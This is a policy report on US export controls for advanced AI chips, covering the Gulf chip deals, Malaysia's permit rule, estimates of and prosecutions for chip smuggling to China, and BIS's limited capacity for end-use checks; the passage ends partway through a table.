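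The foreign ministers' joint statement on the partnership, in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, is mostly about innovation, prosperity and shared security. Yet Saudi Arabia must have promised something more specific in private. According to a US government document that Alper and Nellis of Reuters described in March 2026, the administration had required government assurances from Saudi Arabia before the country could buy advanced chips. The document was a draft rule that would have extended such requests to many more countries.

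Humain had received its first shipment of NVIDIA GPUs by December 30, 2025, but did not disclose how many, according to Ismail (2025), in *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*. It planned to deploy up to 600,000 NVIDIA units over three years, so the November approval covered about 6 percent of that total. In October 2026 it announced a smaller program with NVIDIA of around 27,000 GPUs, starting that quarter, with large deployments from the middle of 2027, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

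The July 2026 rule did not include Saudi Arabia, so the United States kept more control there than in the UAE. If officials learn that Humain has mishandled its first 35,000 chips, they can hold up the rest by not approving another license. In the UAE, they would have to take G42 off a published list or let its approval expire.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Framework of May 2025, full text unpublished | Memorandum and partnership of November 2025, full texts unpublished |
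| Quantity under discussion | Up to 500,000 chips | Up to 600,000 units, in Humain's own plans |
| Approved in November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s for G42 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Delivered | First batch by May 2026, size undisclosed | First shipment by December 2025, size undisclosed |
| License needed in late 2026 | Not for approved recipients | Yes |
| Limits on Chinese users | Customer checks, details unpublished | Unpublished |
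| Reporting duties | Unpublished, apart from G42's voluntary pilot | Unpublished |
| Inspections | An American officer in the country, with audit terms unpublished | Unpublished |
| Investment in the United States | Promised, including matching investment in AI data centers | Promised |
| Penalties | None published | None published |

### The dispute over the Gulf deals

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf states will build large data centers anyway, and that the United States is better off if those centers run on American chips under American supervision. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects Gulf data centers tied to American companies to help the United States spread its technology through the Middle East, Africa and South Asia faster than China can spread its own. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy in the Biden White House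 and now advises the technology company Cisco, doubted that the United States could win the AI race without partners that, like the Gulf states, had both money and energy.

The argument about supervision is good if the supervision is real. A data center that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi is easier to watch than one that runs on Huawei chips. But Huawei had few chips to export in 2025, so the United States could probably have asked for more before approving the sales. For example, it could have required G42's tracking system to be running first, or published the obligations so that Congress and outside experts could check them.

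Critics see the greatest risk in Chinese companies renting the computing power. Mattone (2026) reports this concern about the July rule in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an article in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. Smuggling is a smaller worry at a site like this because American engineers working there would see the empty racks if thousands of GPUs went missing, while a Chinese customer would leave no such trace. The Emiratis reply that operators screen their customers and that G42's system will let Americans verify the screening. That answers the criticism only if the screening rules, which are not public, exclude the right companies.

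The deals also combine security terms with investment. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and in July 2026 it reaffirmed a promise to match its AI data centers at home with spending on American ones. Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* describes investment as a condition for looser export controls for Saudi Arabia too. Matching investment answers one objection, that the deals move computing power out of the United States. But it does not reduce diversion, and it gives American officials a reason to overlook problems that might put the investment at risk.

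In the July rule, BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, notes that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify. This sequence does not prove a trade of favors, and MGX still needs licenses. But promising to favor applications that nobody has filed yet weakens the review, whether or not anyone acted improperly, because officials are supposed to examine the chips, the site and the users before deciding.

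Another defense of the deals is that they set a precedent. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026) presents the approvals as a regulatory model for AI sales to other countries, and the Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it was discussing how to formalize the approach. However, the terms are unpublished, which makes the precedent hard for other governments to follow. Vietnam or Kazakhstan can see that Abu Dhabi offered money and military help, but not what it had to do about smuggling.

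### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia acted against smuggling without a chip agreement. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. American officials had been considering new controls on Malaysia since at least May, so the ministry had good reason to show that it was acting.

The ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law. The section covers goods that are not on the country's control list. A company that knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving them. The ministry was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

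The permit rule gave Malaysian customs officers a legal basis, which they had lacked, for stopping shipments. If a reseller in Penang tried to send servers to Shenzhen, officers could hold the shipment and ask for the permit. The rule also applied to chips that only passed through a Malaysian port, which a license for sales to Malaysian buyers might not cover.

An honest company would comply with the rule, and a careless one might start asking its customers more questions. But a smuggler already willing to lie on export papers could describe the servers as ordinary computers and not apply. A customs officer would have to open the crate and recognize the AI servers, or act on a tip, to catch that shipment. The rule also didn't cover Chinese-owned subsidiaries or remote access, because the chips in those cases stay in Malaysia.

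Malaysia accepted a broader commitment on October 26, 2025, when it signed a trade agreement with the United States. Under one article, Malaysia was to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. This resembles the first condition in Anthropic's proposal, but with lower tariffs in return and no promised quantity of chips. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling took away much of what Malaysia had bargained for and weakened the basis for the agreement.

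BIS imposed a license requirement on Malaysia in November 2026, which suggests that it did not accept the country's promise to police its own exporters as a substitute for American review. This doesn't prove that Malaysia's permit rule failed. A permit lets officials stop chips on their way out, while a license lets them refuse a suspicious buyer before the chips arrive, and a country could reasonably need both.

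### How an agreement could reduce diversion

Suppose a trading company in a partner country orders 200 AI servers and says they are for a local data center, but plans to send them to China. An agreement could interfere with the plan at four points.

Customs records are the first kind of information the two governments could share. The American exporter reports what it shipped, and the partner's customs service records what entered and left the country. By comparing records, the governments could see, for example, that 200 servers arrived and that the same company sent 200 "office computers" to Hong Kong a week later. Neither government could easily notice this alone. The published Gulf documents do not mention sharing customs data, although the working group could have arranged it privately.

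Local police can then search the warehouse, question the staff, seize the servers and charge the director under local law, which BIS cannot do. This requires a local offense, such as the one Malaysia's permit rule created, and police who have been told to pursue it.

Inspection access helps if the servers have reached the data center or were supposed to be there. An American officer already in the country can visit within days and compare serial numbers. The visit is much less useful if the local government takes two months to allow it, as happened in China, or if the officer can see the machines but not the list of customers.

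Finally, the partner's government may act against diversion because it fears losing its supply of chips. This works best in the Gulf. The UAE has spent years planning a campus that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, most of which have not arrived, so it has a strong interest in preventing G42 from diverting any. It has a weaker interest in policing a small trading company unconnected to the campus, unless American officials make clear that they will hold the government responsible for that company too.

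A limitation of the Gulf deals is that their known safeguards concentrate on a few very large data centers, while smugglers have more use for obscure companies that buy a few hundred servers. BIS noted in July 2026 that illicit networks might exploit the UAE's position as a shipping hub. The main protection against diversion through these smaller buyers is still the American license requirement, together with whatever the Emirati customs service does.

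### How an agreement could fail

Vague terms make it hard to tell when a promise has been broken. If the UAE has promised "stringent measures" and some chips disappear, its officials can point to the measures they took, and American officials have no public standard to hold them to. More exact terms may exist in private, but Congress, rival companies and other governments can't tell whether anyone is meeting them, which makes it easier for both sides to ignore a violation.

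A partner government may also intend to keep its commitments but lack the staff to enforce them. Its customs officers have to recognize an AI server, trace the owners of a shell company and understand a cloud provider's records. In the 1990s, even the Commerce Department could not visit most of the computers it had to check. A smaller country with less experience in export controls would probably need training and money, but the published terms of the Gulf deals include neither.

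In the UAE's case, commercial and diplomatic pressure is a bigger problem than lack of capacity. At the March 2026 meeting, American officials called their commitments "ironclad," including continued access to chips as long as the UAE could demonstrate security compliance. That condition matters, but enforcing it by cutting off G42 would also hurt NVIDIA's sales, OpenAI's plans for Stargate UAE, Emirati investment in American data centers and a military partnership. An Emirati official could reasonably guess that the United States would not do this over a few hundred missing GPUs.

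Smaller penalties would be more believable. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank, Hannan Hussain proposes two levels of response, depending on how often chips are diverted and when. G42 might face a delay for one late shipment report and a much heavier penalty for repeated diversion. American officials would not have to choose between ignoring a problem and ending the whole partnership. But the scheme depends on someone detecting each diversion, and a government that expects a penalty for every case it reports may look less carefully.

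Even an agreement that worked perfectly in one country could send smugglers to another, much as the Carnegie Endowment had expected of controls aimed at individual countries. After May 2025, a smuggler who found Dubai too closely watched could set up in Kuala Lumpur, where the seller did not need a BIS license. Separate deals can prevent this only if they cover most of the places smugglers might go, or if BIS keeps a license requirement for countries that have not signed.

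## What smuggling cases and estimates show, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have taken to China. Smugglers hide their shipments, and a buyer in a country such as Malaysia usually did not have to tell the United States what it later did with its chips. So researchers start from known cases and dealers' advertisements, and estimate how much smuggling they have missed. Court papers show more precisely how particular smugglers got their chips, so we can ask whether a country cap or a government agreement would have stopped those smugglers.

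### An estimate for 2024

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the United States extended its chip controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of smuggling on that scale before the extension, but that people in the industry had described large operations by early 2024. Later in 2024, reporters from The Information, a technology news site, interviewed members of eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

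The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, used reporting of this kind to estimate how many chips were smuggled to China in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

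CNAS modeled two kinds of smuggling with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip companies, and send only some of them to China. For example, if one run of the simulation drew twenty such cloud companies, each buying 4,000 chips and diverting half, they would add 40,000 chips to that run's total.

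Nobody knows how many front companies there are, which weakens the CNAS estimate. CNAS based its inputs on reported cases where it could, but many of those reports rely on smugglers' own accounts, and smugglers may exaggerate to impress customers or journalists.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave figures claimed about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards. That implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and several can advertise the same chips.

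### Estimates through 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the newest detailed estimate, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by their speed at 8 bits, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100.

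Epoch AI combined two calculations. For the first, it listed publicly reported cases of chips leaving the lawful supply chain, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

The second calculation started from the Chinese market for smuggled chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It then added an allowance for companies that smuggle chips for their own use without going through dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000.

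Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate by projecting CNAS's figure for 2024 into 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, in which CNAS's median is 136,000 before rounding.

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90 percent range | Median in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | 159,000 |
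| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 | 480,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 | 663,000 |

These estimates share sources, so their similar medians are weaker evidence of accuracy than three independent results would be. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result, Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, and all three relied on some of the same newspaper investigations.

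Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list, or 89 percent. No court has established the quantity in either case, so Epoch AI lets the number of chips Megaspeed diverted be as low as zero in its simulation.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If the known cases put 150,000 H100s in China, and investigators and journalists have found 80 percent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they have found 10 percent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible and chose a median of 25 percent, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable guess, but AI servers are scarcer and much more conspicuous than false tax returns, so the true detection rate could easily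 be higher.

The estimates are good evidence that smuggling is large, since even the low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000 H100s. But they are too imprecise to show whether a policy has worked. A one-third fall in smuggling in one year would be much smaller than the uncertainty about either year's total.

### Chips bought inside the United States

The clearest conviction is that of Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, who pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

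According to his plea agreement, as described by The Wire China, Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs from the computer maker Lenovo. Two Chinese companies paid Hao Global through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. Lenovo thought it was making a sale within the United States, which needs no export license, and said the buyer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. The local news site Covering Katy reported that Hao Global had been inactive since 2014 and operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address.

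Far fewer than 7,000 GPUs reached China. Epoch AI cites a figure of 1,776 from the plea agreement. Hsu and his company had paid for only about a third of the order, and federal agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, according to The Dallas Express. The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to charges against two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) says they conspired separately, and Hsu's guilty plea doesn't prove the charges against them.

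In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a much smaller scheme. Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in real estate, to buy GPUs from an Alabama electronics company and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two of four alleged exports included 400 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Those 400 chips have about as much computing power as 126 H100s.

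### A Thai order that failed

In another case, the seller's questions helped stop the sale. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes a $170 million order for 750 servers that Tommy Shad English placed in October 2023 for a company in Thailand. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. Prosecutors allege that he and two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, always meant to send them there.

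English had already paid more than $20 million when the server company began a compliance review. He asked the company to include Zheng and Kelly in an email discussion. It noticed that Zheng's business was in China and that nobody from the Thai company was on the email, which it called "odd." The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through. English allegedly tried again in April 2024 with a different Thai company and 500 servers, and failed again. Prosecutors charged all three men in March 2026.

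### The Singapore fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men, Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming, with fraud involving servers that might have contained NVIDIA chips. US officials were already investigating whether DeepSeek was getting restricted chips through countries such as Singapore. Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. Epoch AI attributes about $250 million of this to Wei's Aperia group of companies and $140 million to Li, and estimates that the money could have bought 15,600 H100s.

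Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Wei, Woon and a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus in 2023 and 2024 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, found that the servers went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the servers reached China, because deceiving the suppliers is itself the offense.

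Singapore expanded the case in July 2026 by charging four companies. In November, it charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offenses, which involve 917 servers according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The other defendants' charges include money laundering and fraudulent trading (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them.

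### Super Micro

The largest prosecution began in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker, of conspiring with a colleague, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors don't name the server maker, but the Associated Press has identified it as Super Micro.

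Prosecutors allege that the men had an unnamed company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents to show that the company would keep them. They say a shipping firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the company had no way to store or use so many servers and sent most of them on. Epoch AI estimates that the full purchase contained about 80,000 GPUs, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

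That burst of shipments came as companies prepared for the Diffusion Rule to take effect. The timing fits Anthropic's warning that China would use any delay to smuggle chips, but the recent restriction on the H20 had also given Chinese companies a reason to buy smuggled chips.

The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. Surveillance cameras later recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers as they prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement how investigators first learned of the scheme.

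Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro said the defendants had acted against its policies.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power and has subsidiaries in Malaysia. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. NVIDIA accounted for about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, but some could have been in storage or on their way to a data center when NVIDIA counted.

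Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* gives a timeline of the investigation. The Commerce and Justice Departments noticed suspicious activity in 2024. In February 2025, Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. US investigators asked NVIDIA for sales records that May, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. American officials also inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who left in August 2025.

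On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive who allegedly helped divert servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao remains a fugitive.

Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted Sun that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If this is true, the hold only led the smugglers to use another company's name in a different country.

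The indictment doesn't accuse Alice Huang of wrongdoing, and Megaspeed calls its business lawful. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) notes that newspapers have reported larger sums, including almost $12 billion in orders that Megaspeed arranged for Chinese companies. That figure doesn't belong in the count of smuggled chips because it covers orders rather than deliveries.

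### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

In 2025, an NVIDIA spokesperson dismissed Anthropic's examples of smuggling as "tall tales." On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Huang defended NVIDIA by saying it had followed the rules. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed NVIDIA had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he promised to keep investigating. He argued that no company could stop smuggling alone, and listed NVIDIA's new measures, including a chief compliance officer and software to help detect smuggling. He also blamed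 a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Huang's statement could be true even if the highest estimates of smuggling are right. It covers only what NVIDIA believed about its own customers, and in many of these cases the smugglers bought from server makers such as Super Micro, Lenovo and Dell. It is harder to say whether NVIDIA should have suspected Megaspeed before the government asked for its records.

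At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

### Would a cap, a threshold or an agreement have helped?

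The table compares what would have happened if each policy had been in force at the time, assuming the allegations are true. The cap is the Diffusion Rule's 50,000 H100s per country. The threshold is either the rule's 1,700 H100s or the 300 that the Carnegie Endowment proposed. The agreement is a hypothetical one in which the transit country's government shares customs records with the United States and investigates suspicious buyers, which is more than the published deals require.

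| Case | National cap | Review-free threshold | Agreement with the transit country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | No effect, because Lenovo sold the GPUs inside the United States | No effect, for the same reason | Probably little effect, because the known role of the foreign intermediaries was to pass on money |
| Janford Realtor | No effect, because 400 A100s would hardly use any of the cap | No effect, because the A100s equal only 126 H100s | Might have stopped it, if Malaysian or Thai customs officers had opened the shipments |
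| Thai order | No effect, because the order was about a tenth of the cap | Would have sent the order to US officials under either threshold | Might have revealed it, because Thai officials could have checked the buyer |
| Singapore | No effect, because about 15,600 H100s would fit under the cap | Would have sent the purchases to US officials, who might have believed the same false statements | Probably would have revealed it, because customs records would show servers leaving for Malaysia |
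| Super Micro | Would have limited it to about a third of the alleged purchases, if all went through one country | Would have sent the purchases to US officials under either threshold | Might have revealed it, because local police could have asked where the servers were |
| Megaspeed | Would have limited its licensed imports, but not orders through Japan | Would have sent its large orders to US officials, but not orders through Japan | Might have revealed it sooner, if Malaysia had checked Megaspeed's data centers |

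(The figure for the Thai order assumes eight H100s in each of the 600 servers.)

The national cap would have made a difference only in the two largest cases. Together, the caps would have been far too high to limit smuggling. They add up to 6 million H100s across about 120 countries, nine times Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

Smugglers could not easily have used all those countries, though. Most of the known routes run through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, whose caps total 150,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2025 alone is 480,000. The caps would therefore have forced smugglers to find buyers in more countries, or to use small orders that did not count toward the caps.

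Lowering the threshold from 1,700 to 300 would not have changed which of the six cases exceeded it, because Janford's alleged shipments were below both figures and the large purchases were above both. The larger gap was that sellers had usually needed no license for sales to Southeast Asia. BIS began to close that gap in November 2026.

A lower threshold would have mattered more once smugglers adapted. To get 103,000 H100s in a year (CNAS's median estimate for 2024) through unreviewed orders, they would have needed about 60 shell companies under the original threshold and about 340 under Carnegie's. Each extra company would have given investigators another chance to detect the smuggling.

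Officials might not have refused the large orders, because they would have seen the same false documents as the sellers. But officials don't earn commissions, whereas in the Super Micro case the people accused of deceiving the compliance staff were colleagues trying to make sales. The Thai order shows that simple questions can work when someone is willing to lose the sale. BIS would have needed enough staff to ask them, and CNAS calculates that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's yearly budget for enforcing export controls.

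Singapore's prosecution is the best evidence that a transit country can act against smugglers. Singapore charged the first three men in February 2025, before the United States had made its chip deals with the Gulf governments, so it did not need the promise of more chips to act. Most of the alleged fraud took place in 2023 and 2024, so an agreement might have led Singapore to act earlier. It might also have led Malaysia to trace where the servers went next.

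The alleged order through Japan is a problem for all three policies. Under the Diffusion Rule, Japan had no cap, and a company based there could have bought the servers without a license. An agreement with Singapore or Malaysia wouldn't have covered the sale. To catch it, someone would have had to find out who was paying the Japanese company.

### Smuggling that nobody caught

The people in these cases may not be typical smugglers. They sent incriminating text messages and copied the wrong people on emails, and the Thai order failed partly because of these mistakes. More careful smugglers are less likely to appear in court papers. American prosecutors can also act most easily when a defendant or seller is in the United States, so a scheme run entirely between a Malaysian reseller and a Chinese buyer might never reach an American court. Selling these chips is legal in China, so the sale wouldn't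 be prosecuted there either.

Small shipments are probably missing too. Reporters for *The New York Times* found nearly 100 Chinese shops that claimed to sell restricted chips, and Epoch AI's list includes a student who brought in only six. A few hundred people carrying small numbers of chips would add little to the total, but neither a cap nor a review threshold would affect them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply records that governments would use to find them later.

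The estimates and the prosecutions also largely leave out remote access. Epoch AI excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. At the hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Chinese customers could have been using some of Megaspeed's 86,000 accounted-for GPUs while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

None of the six cases involves chips sent through the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Exporters have needed licenses for both countries since 2023, so licensing may have deterred smugglers, but the two countries had also received few of their approved chips by the end of 2025. Almost everything in the six cases happened before then, so they provide very little evidence about whether the Gulf agreements or Malaysia's permit rule have reduced smuggling. Prosecutors may need another year or two to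 bring cases that provide better evidence.

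## How the United States tries to find out where exported chips are

BIS has no system that tracks chips after export. Officials rely on license files, trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and visits to buyers, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Since 2025, Congress has been considering whether to require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are, perhaps by having the chips respond to signals from servers at known locations.

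### One shipment, from order to resale

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a Malaysian cloud company ordered 400 servers, each with eight H100s, from a distributor in Singapore. The servers came from a factory in Taiwan. BIS did not yet require a license for such a sale.

The distributor kept the purchase order, and perhaps a signed statement about how the buyer would use the servers. The server maker knew the distributor and possibly the buyer. NVIDIA knew how many GPUs it had supplied to the server maker. None of them had to tell BIS about the order. A company that ships from the United States normally files a declaration with the American authorities, but these servers left from Taiwan, so the paperwork went to Taiwanese customs. Feldgoise gives manufacturing abroad as one reason American law enforcement finds it hard to detect diversion or intervene.

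Malaysian customs recorded the servers when they arrived, and the company's technicians presumably listed the serial numbers as they installed them. US officials would not have seen either record unless Malaysia or the company shared it. The company would have needed a US license and a Malaysian permit to send half of the servers on to Shenzhen, but a smuggler would not have applied for them.

The table shows what BIS would have learned at each stage under different arrangements. The duties of a validated end user are the ones set out in the Diffusion Rule. An agreement can be combined with any of the arrangements in the other columns.

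| Stage | No license | License | Validated end user | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Nothing | Buyer, stated use and purchase order | The company's ownership and foreign ties, from its application | Local records on who owns the buyer |
| Export | A declaration, if the goods leave from the United States | The same | The same | Nothing |
| Arrival | Nothing | Nothing, unless the license requires a report | Reports of losses on the way | Customs records |
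| Installation | Nothing | Nothing, unless the license requires a report | An inventory twice a year | Permission to visit |
| Resale | Nothing, unless the seller applies for a license | The same | Missing servers in the next inventory | Customs records and a local investigation |

With an ordinary license, the record of a chip's location usually ends with the address on the application. A validated company's inventories extend that record for years, but the company writes them itself, so a dishonest one could keep listing servers it had sold. Someone therefore has to check in person, at least occasionally.

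### Who makes the visits

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-license check, an official looks into the buyer before BIS decides on the application, and might find that a supposed data center is an empty office. In a post-shipment verification, BIS checks whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carry out many of these checks. They also advise the embassies, meet companies and deal with foreign ministries. There were only 11 officers in 2025, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a California congresswoman's proposal to require at least 30. Some covered several countries, and dozens of countries had no officer. In fiscal year 2024 the officers made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries.

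These checks covered every kind of controlled export, so AI chips probably accounted for few of them. A BIS official told the Senate that the overwhelming majority of checks in 2023 targeted either Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries or exports that might reach China (Kurland, 2024).

The host government has to agree to a visit and can delay it until the servers are gone. BIS can punish the company for the delay. In 2023 it put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List because nobody had scheduled their checks in time. A missed check is a useful warning about a buyer, but BIS still doesn't know where the goods are.

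The checks have been uneven. In May 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how BIS looked for diversion to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check, recorded the results and followed up on violations. In June, the office's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not done enough to enforce its controls for China and Hong Kong. Neither audit was about AI chips in Southeast Asia, but poor choices about which buyers to visit would matter there too, because BIS can visit only a fraction of them.

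Inspectors also have to be able to tell real servers from replicas. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case might have fooled an inspector who only read the serial number stickers, but probably not one who asked the staff to switch on a few servers.

### Money and officers

BIS's enforcement unit received $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the unit's head (Peters, 2026). Its budget rose to $122 million in fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested $301 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that this funding would increase the unit from 299 positions to 669, and the enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. The budget for the whole bureau, including licensing, was $235 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 was $450 million,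 according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

Kessler said that his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. The inspector general's findings about unfinished enforcement cases support his claim, though an agency head who wants more money has an incentive to make it. Some of the overseas officials Kessler counted may not be export control officers, so the number who make checks may have grown by less than the rise from 11 to 25 suggests.

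### How many sites could BIS visit?

Any estimate depends on the number of sites to visit, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If a third of this were outside the United States and China, and the average large site held 10,000 H100-equivalents, there would be about 500 large sites to visit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also lists 500 systems, but the match is a coincidence, because that list includes American and Chinese systems and goes back to 2019.

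If 11 officers did all 1,400 checks in 2024, each did about 127. The figures in the table would hold if every official abroad kept up this pace and made a tenth of their visits to large AI sites. A site with 10,000 GPUs has around 1,250 servers and could take much longer than an ordinary check, so the last column is calculated as if it takes as long as five ordinary checks.

| Officials abroad | Checks a year | Checks at large AI sites | Share of 500 sites visited | Share if a site takes as long as five checks |
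|---|---|---|---|---|
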